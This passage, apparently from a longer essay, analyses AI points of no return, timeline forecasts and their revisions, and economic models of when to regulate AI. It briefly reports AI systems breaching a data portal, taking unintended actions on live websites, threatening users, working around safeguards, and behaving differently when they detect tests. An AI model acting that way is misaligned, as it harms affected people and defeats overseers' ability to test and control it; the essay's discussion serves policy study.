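One objection to the soft point is that political will can return. Voters who lose their jobs to AI might elect a government that promises to restrict it, and a leader who ignored the danger one year might make it a priority the next. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, on their book's website, that governments had made no serious response as of August 2025, but this doesn't prove that they never will.

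Alfour replied that he meant a state in which institutions are so captive that no independent will to govern remains. This would be a real point of no return, but it is a much stronger claim than saying that AI has become popular or profitable. Such a state would be a form of lock-in, so the claim needs the same kind of evidence as other claims about lock-in.

A deeper objection is that a point of no return is relative to someone's plan for intervening, rather than a property of the world itself. If a net can stop a falling 1 kg ball only while the ball's momentum is below 20 kg·m/s, the last moment to use it is about two seconds after the ball starts to fall. With a net twice as strong, it is about four seconds. The ball falls the same way in both cases, so its point of no return can't be defined without specifying the net.

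In AI, too, the point of no return depends on who is acting. A few researchers who cannot persuade rival companies to stop may have passed it even if a government that could close the data centres has not. Kokotajlo's definition partly allows for this, since it refers to what "we AI risk reducers" can still do. But a date is of little use unless the group and the measure are specified, just as a climate deadline is of little use without the policy it assumes.

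### The case that AI is normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a critical point beyond which humanity cannot stay in control. They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades, with people making most of the important choices.

Their argument begins with the difference between inventing something and using it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the infection.

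AI has improved enormously since 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Narayanan's reason, given in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, is that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but much of that learning has to happen in organisations doing real work.

Slow adoption gives people repeated chances to correct mistakes. The self-driving car company Cruise expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence, while Waymo became the market leader. After the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, new rules added circuit breakers that halt trading. If AI harms also arrive one at a time and where people can see them, the premise that late action is futile is false.

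They also distinguish capability, meaning what a system can do, from power, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. A model that could design a medical experiment has no power to carry it out until people give it access to patients. Even if the model becomes more capable, people can still withhold that access, monitor the system, or make its actions reversible.

For harm that isn't prevented, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand damage and recover. Their main example is computer security. Tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and defenders used them to repair their own systems. In the early years, 15-year-olds brought down major websites, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the AI transition to be smooth by default either. They accept that criminals can misuse a new model before the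 rest of the economy adopts it, so their case on misuse relies on defence rather than slow diffusion.

Critics argue that the next technology may arrive before society has adjusted to the last one. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50% chance that less than four years will separate AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs from AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields, and a 25% chance that less than one year will. If the gap is that short, employers might still be working out how to use the first kind when the second appears. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects may not stay gradual.

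The argument that slow adoption protects people is also weakest inside AI companies, where runaway AI development could begin. Hospitals and courts take years to trust a new system, but an AI company can use its latest model for its own research the day training ends. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that AI already automated a significant part of AI research.

The essay leaves other gaps. It excludes military AI, and it describes social media as a case where competition was damaging, harm was hard to trace and regulators were slow. Many uses of AI could resemble social media more than self-driving cars.

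*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) compares the view of AI as a normal technology with AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid AI takeover. Both treat AI as a largely normal tool until much stronger AGI appears, if it ever does. Repeated correction is therefore a good description of how people have handled AI so far, but the two sides disagree about whether it will keep working once systems can do most of what their overseers do.

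### How AI thresholds differ from climate thresholds

No AI threshold is as well supported as the Atlantic circulation's. The range for that threshold is very wide, but it lies on a scale that scientists can measure and comes from models that they can compare with past climates.

AI has no measure comparable to global average temperature for climate tipping points. Analysts can measure computing power, test scores or hours of use, but nobody has shown that any particular level of these leads to loss of control or lock-in. GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this was very weak evidence that it could practise law. Test scores are an even poorer guide to whether a system could escape human control, because that also depends on the security around it and the access people have given it.

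Probabilities for such outcomes are hard to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. They compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements showed that it would not. They think research might likewise show that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero.

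That may be right about technical questions, such as whether a training method produces hidden goals. It is less convincing about whether a company will release a model too early or a government will give one control of its army, because those are human decisions that no measurement can settle in advance. Emissions are decisions too, but once the carbon dioxide is in the air, physics determines how an ice sheet responds. With AI, people decide how hard to push development and also much of what follows, including how much access to give a system and whether to switch it off.

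This gives people more chances to avoid an AI threshold than a climate one. It also makes the threshold harder to agree on. In the laboratory games, groups that did not know where the threshold lay usually cooperated less.

AI thresholds can also move quickly. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so a limit on computing power that was safe one year might be too high the next. Better security and monitoring could raise the threshold by allowing people to control systems that would have been too dangerous before.

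## How AI timelines are turned into deadlines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI capability will arrive. Turning it into a deadline takes two more numbers: how long before the arrival the point of no return comes, and the lead time of the protective measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous capability will arrive at the end of 2033, that the last chance to prevent the harm comes two years earlier, and that a system of international inspections would take five years to set up. The last date to start is then

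2033 − 2 − 5 = 2026

Governments would have to begin by the end of 2026, seven years before the capability existed.

The two-year gap is the weakest of these numbers, because most forecasters predict capabilities rather than points of no return. Kokotajlo thinks people may lose influence well before AI takes over. Ord, in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, treated the arrival of transformative AI as the deadline for solving alignment, which makes the gap zero. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI system that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but thinks humanity is unlikely to pass the point of no return that year. If the point of no return comes after the capability, forecasters have to add the gap to the capability date instead of subtracting it.

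### One forecast, many deadlines

A single arrival date also hides how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose instead that the point of no return has a 25% chance of falling by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2031 and an 80% chance by the end of 2040. If work begins in January 2027, a measure that takes two years will be in time with probability 75%, a five-year measure with probability 50%, and a fourteen-year measure with probability 20%. The same figures give a last starting date for each measure, depending on how much risk people accept:

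| Lead time | For a 75% chance of being in time | For a 50% chance | For a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | End of 2026 | End of 2029 | End of 2038 |
| 5 years | End of 2023 | End of 2026 | End of 2035 |
| 14 years | End of 2014 | End of 2017 | End of 2026 |

The fourteen-year measure had to start by 2017 to have an even chance of success. Starting it now still makes sense if a one-in-five chance is enough to justify it.

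The slow measures have the earliest deadlines, but another year of delay lowers the two-year measure's chance of finishing in time by more than the five-year measure's. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, waiting until January 2028 lowers the two-year measure's chance from 75% to 67% and the five-year measure's from 50% to 47%. The two-year measure loses more because the point of no return is more likely to fall in 2029 than in 2032.

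### Choosing between quick and slow work

If all three measures would do the same amount of good, the two-year one is the best choice. The five-year measure has to do 1.5 times as much good to match it, and the fourteen-year measure 3.75 times as much.

Someone with time for only one project should pick the one with the highest expected value, however uncertain the timeline. The case for a mix applies to governments, funders and movements, which divide the work of many people and get less from each person they add to the same project. If the value of each measure rises with the logarithm of the effort put into it, as Cotton-Barratt assumed for safety research, the best split is proportional to each measure's chance of being in time. The two-year measure then gets 52% of the effort, the five-year one 34% and the fourteen-year one 14%. If the fourteen-year measure would do 3.75 times as much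 good as either of the others, its share rises to 37.5%. A funder certain that the point of no return will fall in 2030 would put everything into the two-year measure.

Quick measures can also give slow ones more time. If the two-year measure, once in effect, postponed the point of no return by three years, the five-year measure's chance of success would rise from 50% to 75%.

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay from the Global Priorities Project, advised people worried about existential risk to spend the next decade mainly on choosing the right direction, improving their own skills and organisations, and recruiting. Most research on specific risks, Ord argued, should wait until later. He also favoured building money, political influence and supporters early, because people can redirect these if they turn out to be wrong about the threat.

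That advice relied on a long timeline. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among the leading AI researchers surveyed, the median was 2050. Most of the risk from AI therefore seemed to be 25 to 35 years away. Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038, which is 12 years away, and he told Wiblin that he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

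Even on a shorter timeline, recruiting can be better than direct work if the movement grows fast enough. If it grows by 20% a year, an hour of recruiting now produces about 2.5 hours of work in five years, or 12.8 hours in fourteen. In the invented example, the chances that the point of no return still lies ahead at those dates are 50% and 20%, so the expected amounts of useful work are 1.2 and 2.6 hours. Both are better than an hour of direct work today. At 10% growth, both fall to about 0.8 hours, so direct work today is better. Ord expected growth to slow once the easiest people to reach had joined, which favours direct work sooner.

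One reader of the 2014 essay objected that a movement needs something to form around. The reader argued that people who do interesting research attract researchers, while people who only talk about doing it attract others who like to talk about it. Ord had partly allowed for this by accepting that early research might win academic respect or show whether a risk was credible.

The decade that Ord wanted people to spend mainly on preparation ended in 2024, so even by the original schedule it is time for more direct work. Ord's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* still defends slow investments, such as starting new research fields and growing organisations, because they can achieve more if AI arrives late. Mowshowitz similarly considers a plan for AI bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later.

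### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project, the research group where Kokotajlo works, has revised its forecasts several times in public:

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, but the authors' medians are later |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding about 3–5 years later than the old one did |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
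| August 2026 | Dates move slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

These forecasts are for different milestones. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone, at which the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

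The series began with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, not their median, the year by which they thought AGI was as likely as not. The two can be years apart. In the invented example, 2027 and 2028 each have a 12.5% chance of containing the point of no return, more than any later year, but the median is the end of 2031. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's launch post, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast" case.

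AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the dates later, partly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Some newspapers then compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median year in the new one, which made the change look larger than it was. The Longterm Wiki summarises the team's correction.

In the spring, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the dates earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because AI agents were improving at coding faster than expected. They relied mainly on the time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluation organisation METR of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need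 from three years to one. With a steady 4-month doubling time, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months, because tripling the horizon takes about 1.6 doublings. The AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The required horizon is largely guesswork. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this a huge weakness of the method and doubted that any finite horizon marked the arrival of an automated coder. By August they preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up software engineers.

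The large revision came in November, after METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, with perhaps 80% of the current acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of progress this fast by November below 4%. The group now gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

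Their estimates for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. For the earliest date, they used only the runs of their existing model that matched the 1.7 figure, though such runs were very unlikely under that model. Adding an estimate of how fast progress had been in May made the result later. They published quickly because of the urgency and warned of possible modelling errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

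METR's figure is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If 80% of that smaller acceleration were due to AI, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.7. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but weak evidence for any particular month.

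Revising a forecast by a year or two can greatly change how much time is left to act. Suppose a measure takes two years to prepare and has to be ready before AI automates coding. Under Kokotajlo's earlier median forecast, work had to start by late 2027. Under the April 2026 median, it had to start by mid-2026, two or three months after the update. If the measure instead has to be ready before a superhuman AI researcher, and one arrives in 2027, the deadline for starting passed in 2025. An official who followed only the central dates would have concluded within a year that there was plenty of time, then that there was almost none, and then that it was too late.

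### Forecasters who still disagree

Others shortened their timelines at about the same time. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

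AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics. Patel accepts that AI has been much better at solving well-defined problems than at inventing new theories, but argues that this matters less in AI research, where companies want to know whether a method produces better models and care little about theory for its own sake. The comparison is persuasive for small experiments but less so for large ones, because checking a proof takes few resources, while a full training run ties up many chips.

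Computing power is central to the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep speeding up AI research for long with a fixed supply of chips and data.

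In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but called this a naive extrapolation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also thinks it could arrive that soon.

| Forecaster | What would arrive | Forecast |
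|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

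The forecasts vary partly because the forecasters are predicting different things. Full automation, for example, may require robots and changes in many industries, so someone whose median for it is 2040 could still expect a point of no return much earlier. Erdil's estimate of a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is more relevant to most AI deadlines than his 2040 median.

### Deadlines in politics and the press

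Press warnings had used the language of tipping points and closing windows before the November revisions. On 15 September, *TIME* published Billy Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), an article about growing alarm in the AI industry after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Eight days later it ran Andrea Miotti's opinion piece *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), which urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

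In November, Al Jazeera reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. In early December, US Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency", according to Newsweek.

Guterres's deadline is for reaching an agreement, which would then take time to have any effect. If countries met the deadline and needed another year to implement the agreement, protection would begin in late 2028. That would probably be in time if Erdil is right, but if Lifland and colleagues are right, a superhuman AI researcher would probably already exist by then.

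The phrases "while we still can" and "national emergency" set no date, so nobody can later accuse the speaker of missing one. They are also less useful than a date to a government deciding whether a five-year measure is worth starting. A prohibition on superintelligence, for instance, needs laws, inspectors and probably agreements with other countries, and "while we still can" does not indicate whether there is time for them.

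A headline can also lead readers to remember only the early end of a forecast, as happened with the 12-year climate deadline. The government technology site Nextgov reported in the headline of John Croxton's article *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". This fairly describes what some experts think, but readers can easily forget "may" and "as soon as".

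### When the date moves

If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, critics will say the AI Futures Project was wrong, and many people will remember only the year in the title of its scenario. The usual reply is that a forecast is a distribution, so it isn't refuted when the event doesn't happen in the most likely year. In the invented example, there is a 75% chance of getting through 2028 without passing the point of no return. If that happens, the chance of passing it by the end of 2031 falls from 50% to 33%, which is still high.

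This reply is correct, but a forecaster who could explain away any outcome would deserve no credit. People who predicted an early date should lose some trust if nothing happens by then, and the amount can be calculated from the forecasters' probabilities. If someone trusts Kokotajlo and Erdil equally, and takes their probabilities of an intelligence explosion before 2029 to be 50% and 20%, then trust in Kokotajlo's view should fall from 50% to about 38% if none happens by then. It should rise to about 71% if one does, though neither result would settle whose method was better.

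Recent forecasts of AI progress have more often been too slow than too fast. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

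Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two is only a rough guide to their accuracy on more distant events. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters were about right on AI test scores for 2025, and that their median date for human-level AI was 2030. But those whose medians were 2030 or earlier predicted the scores no better than those with later medians, so accuracy on the scores did not show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

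People who predict disaster and postpone it whenever the date passes deserve little trust. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. It made both changes before the dates had passed and explained why, as honest forecasters should when the evidence changes. But the dates moved so much in under a year that readers should expect them to move again.

Early warnings can be worth giving even if they make later ones less credible. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the point of no return comes by the end of 2028, and that a warning tied to that year would raise the chance of preventing disaster in that case from zero to 40%. If the point of no return doesn't come by then, people take later warnings less seriously, and the chance of preventing a later disaster falls from 40% to 30%. The warning adds 10 percentage points to the overall chance of preventing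 disaster (0.25 × 40) and subtracts 7.5 (0.75 × 10), so it is worth giving. If the chance of preventing a later disaster fell by more than about 13 points, staying silent would be better. Nobody has measured either effect for AI.

People also defend early action as insurance that requires little sacrifice and is worth having even if the early forecasts are probably wrong. Suppose an early intelligence explosion would certainly cause the loss of everything at stake, but a particular measure would halve the risk of that loss. The measure is worth up to 25% of what is at stake if the chance of an explosion is 50%, and up to 10% if the chance is 20%. If it requires giving up 5%, it is worth taking on either estimate, so governments do not need to settle the dispute between Kokotajlo and Erdil before they train inspectors or draft emergency laws.

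Kokotajlo's estimate would justify a measure that costs 15%, but Erdil's would not. A long pause in AI development may cost that much. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and the AI Futures Project has published a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, though he agrees with Kokotajlo that the world needs a workable plan.

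## Regulating AI before or after the evidence arrives

Erdil's view that it is too early to pause AI leaves open how anyone would know when the time had come. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why this is hard to judge for any technology. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. A British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

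Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and policies that they could correct quickly and cheaply after a mistake. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem of when to regulate.

For AI, the current version of this problem is the "evidence dilemma". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn policymakers that AI is improving rapidly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned only that early measures could be "ineffective or unnecessary". Adding the risk of entrenchment makes the two sides of the dilemma more alike, since a bad law can be as hard to remove as a harmful technology.

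The 2025 edition also describes two kinds of rule that may ease the dilemma. One takes effect when new evidence of a risk appears, and the other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. If the evidence stays unclear, the first kind lets development continue and the second prevents release.

### Whether a clear warning will come

Waiting for evidence before regulating AI works only if the evidence arrives in time to act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that it would in *There's No Fire Alarm for AGI* (2017). He cited a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of people who were alone reported the smoke, but someone reported it in only 38% of groups of three. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to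 leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no such signal for AGI and thought experts would still disagree about its timing shortly before it arrived.

Nine years later, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, made a related argument in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision. The figure reflects basic disagreements about AI that he does not expect anyone to resolve until it is too late to change course. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he wants a pause now.

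Incidents from 2026 give some evidence of how people react to warnings. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister had called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". It also reported that Australia was planning a crackdown on AI. In October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

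These responses count against the idea that people will ignore every warning short of a catastrophe. They are weaker evidence against Irving, because the incidents have not settled the disagreements he describes. People who see AI as a normal technology can point out that the damage was small and the problem is now being corrected, while those who fear losing control can reply that agents got round restrictions, and that more capable ones might do so where nobody can repair the damage.

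The warning was also slow to reach the Australian government, which did not learn of the June breach until September. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in the spring, it grows by about two thirds during a three-month delay.

Outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* (Milmo, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for OpenAI's product releases, resigned because he thought the company's "culture is broken".

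Better testing could warn of dangers earlier than incidents do, but Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers may miss a dangerous capability. This makes it less reassuring than it used to be when a test finds no dangerous capability, although a test that does find one is still informative.

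Even a reliable test might leave little time to respond. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Go is unusually favourable to AI because a program can play millions of games against itself, with a clear result each time. AI progress gives more warning in work that depends on slow experiments or other people's cooperation.

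In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) is more hopeful about scientific agreement, but she also worries about its pace. The chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, 94 years before the IPCC's first report. AI changes so fast that studies go out of date before researchers can repeat them. In 2025, METR found that AI tools from early that year made experienced programmers slightly slower. When it tried to test later tools, programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to risk working without AI.

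But Cotra thinks researchers have far more to study than anyone expected a decade ago, when people were still debating whether anyone would build AI agents or connect them to the internet. Researchers have now seen thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. She thinks scientists have a real chance of agreeing in time on enough facts to justify serious technical standards, though she gives no probability.

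### How much evidence to ask for

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues argue that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from gathering that evidence. Companies hold much of it, and researchers tend to study the effects that are easiest to measure. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers had discounted safety warnings partly because of those successes.

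Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence on AI with how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is always wrong. Scientists already had strong evidence by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer, but they have no comparable evidence on AI takeover.

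Casper and colleagues make a better argument when they separate rules that restrict AI from rules that make companies test, document and report. A government needs less proof of harm to justify the second kind, because these rules cost less and help produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules and find that all seven jurisdictions they examined, including the United States, China and the European Union, could do much more to meet them.

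### How economists model learning about AI

Several economists have modelled how quickly to adopt a technology that may prove harmful. Their advice depends mainly on how people learn about the harm and whether they can stop using the technology afterwards.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows more productive faster than the old one. A disaster may later reveal that the technology is harmful, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. People learn only by waiting, and each year without a disaster makes one less likely. A sector should switch once

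gain from using the technology this year > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck with it

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the harm would appear, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In the numerical example, these start at 20%, 5% and 50%, so a sector that switches at the beginning runs a 0.5% risk per year of getting stuck with a harmful technology.

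The best adoption path starts slowly and then speeds up. Suppose productivity grows by 2.6% a year with the new technology and by 2% with the old one. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that the new technology is harmful has fallen to about 8%, but by their formula only about 3% of sectors should have switched to it. Half should have switched after 35 years, and all of them a little after 40.

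If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage if it proves harmful, and a short delay matters little to people who expect fast growth for a very long time.

The speed of learning matters at least as much as the growth rate. If the harm would appear after 5 years on average instead of 20, the same formula gives full adoption after about 21 years in the slower-growing case. Acemoglu and Lensman chose these values for illustration and stress that the true values are very uncertain.

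Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption that people learn by waiting. If harms show up only in real use, wider adoption reveals them sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but also does damage of 4 in each period if it is harmful. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. People who cannot learn anything should adopt the technology if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. For people who can learn, the best level of adoption in the first period is as follows:

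| Chance that it is harmful | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Learning from tests, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 27% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 35% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(In the two middle columns, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology. In the last column, tests have a 50% chance of discovering it. Gans's 2024 draft contains slips in the algebra for some cut-offs, so these figures come directly from its description of costs and benefits.)

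At a 35% chance of harm, adopting a reversible technology loses 0.4 on average in the first period. It is still worthwhile because full adoption reveals whether the technology is harmful. If it is harmless, which has a 65% chance, people can keep using it for a further benefit worth 0.9. If people could not stop using a harmful technology, they would learn of the harm too late to act on it. At a 20% chance of harm, people should wait for test results if they can learn from tests, but start with partial adoption if they can learn only from use.

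Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can survive and study. The argument for faster adoption does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

Testing on a small group is a compromise between laboratory tests and full release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) propose a two-stage rule in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A regulator first either approves a system for immediate release or requires a trial with a set number of users. After a trial, the regulator either allows full release or makes the developer withdraw the system. Britain's financial regulator has used similar trials since 2015, and more than 50 others have copied the idea.

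Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax on the damage AI causes is not enough, even though economists usually prefer to tax harmful activities. Developers who are too optimistic about their system expect to pay little tax, so they release it too readily. A regulator who cannot tell what developers believe cannot set the tax to correct for their optimism.

The two-stage rule assumes two things that are doubtful for advanced AI. The first is that developers can withdraw the system after the trial, which they cannot do once they have published its weights. The second is that the trial gives an unbiased measure of long-run harm. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even a very large trial could make it look safer than it is.

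In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning from use with learning from time, and assume that nobody can reverse the technology. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can scale up a technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises its plans as evidence arrives. For example, it might let a system double in size next year if audits find nothing worrying, but grow by only 10% if they find a problem.

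Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company is more willing to take risks than society, because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gains. The company would therefore stay below the cap only if it had learned something that made waiting worthwhile, and society then benefits from the delay too. They prove that the cap gives the best possible guarantee against the worst case, whatever the company knows. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the cap is also the only rule that both gives this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

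Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that the theorems do not show where to set the cap, who should set it or how to enforce it. People who disagree about whether AI is likely to be catastrophic would choose very different caps, but they could still agree on the form of the rule. That agreement is useful when they expect new evidence to bring their estimates closer together.

The right model depends on the kind of harm. A school can try an AI tutor, measure what pupils learn and stop if the results are bad, although Acemoglu and Lensman suspect that schools would find the tutor hard to give up. People cannot learn about AI takeover by trial and error, and years without a takeover by weak systems teach them little about stronger ones. They have to rely mostly on tests and experiments with less capable systems. In Gans's model, learning from tests is a reason to delay an irreversible step, provided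 somebody runs the tests.

### The case for waiting

In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that governments should usually hold off on regulating AI rather than try to keep up with it. He borrows the idea of a real option from finance, where a company has the right to make an investment but can delay the decision until it knows more. He argues that a legislature that waits can still pass a law later, and that the later law will be better because legislators will know which problems are real.

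Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level, in addition to the courts and the powers to protect consumers and recall products.

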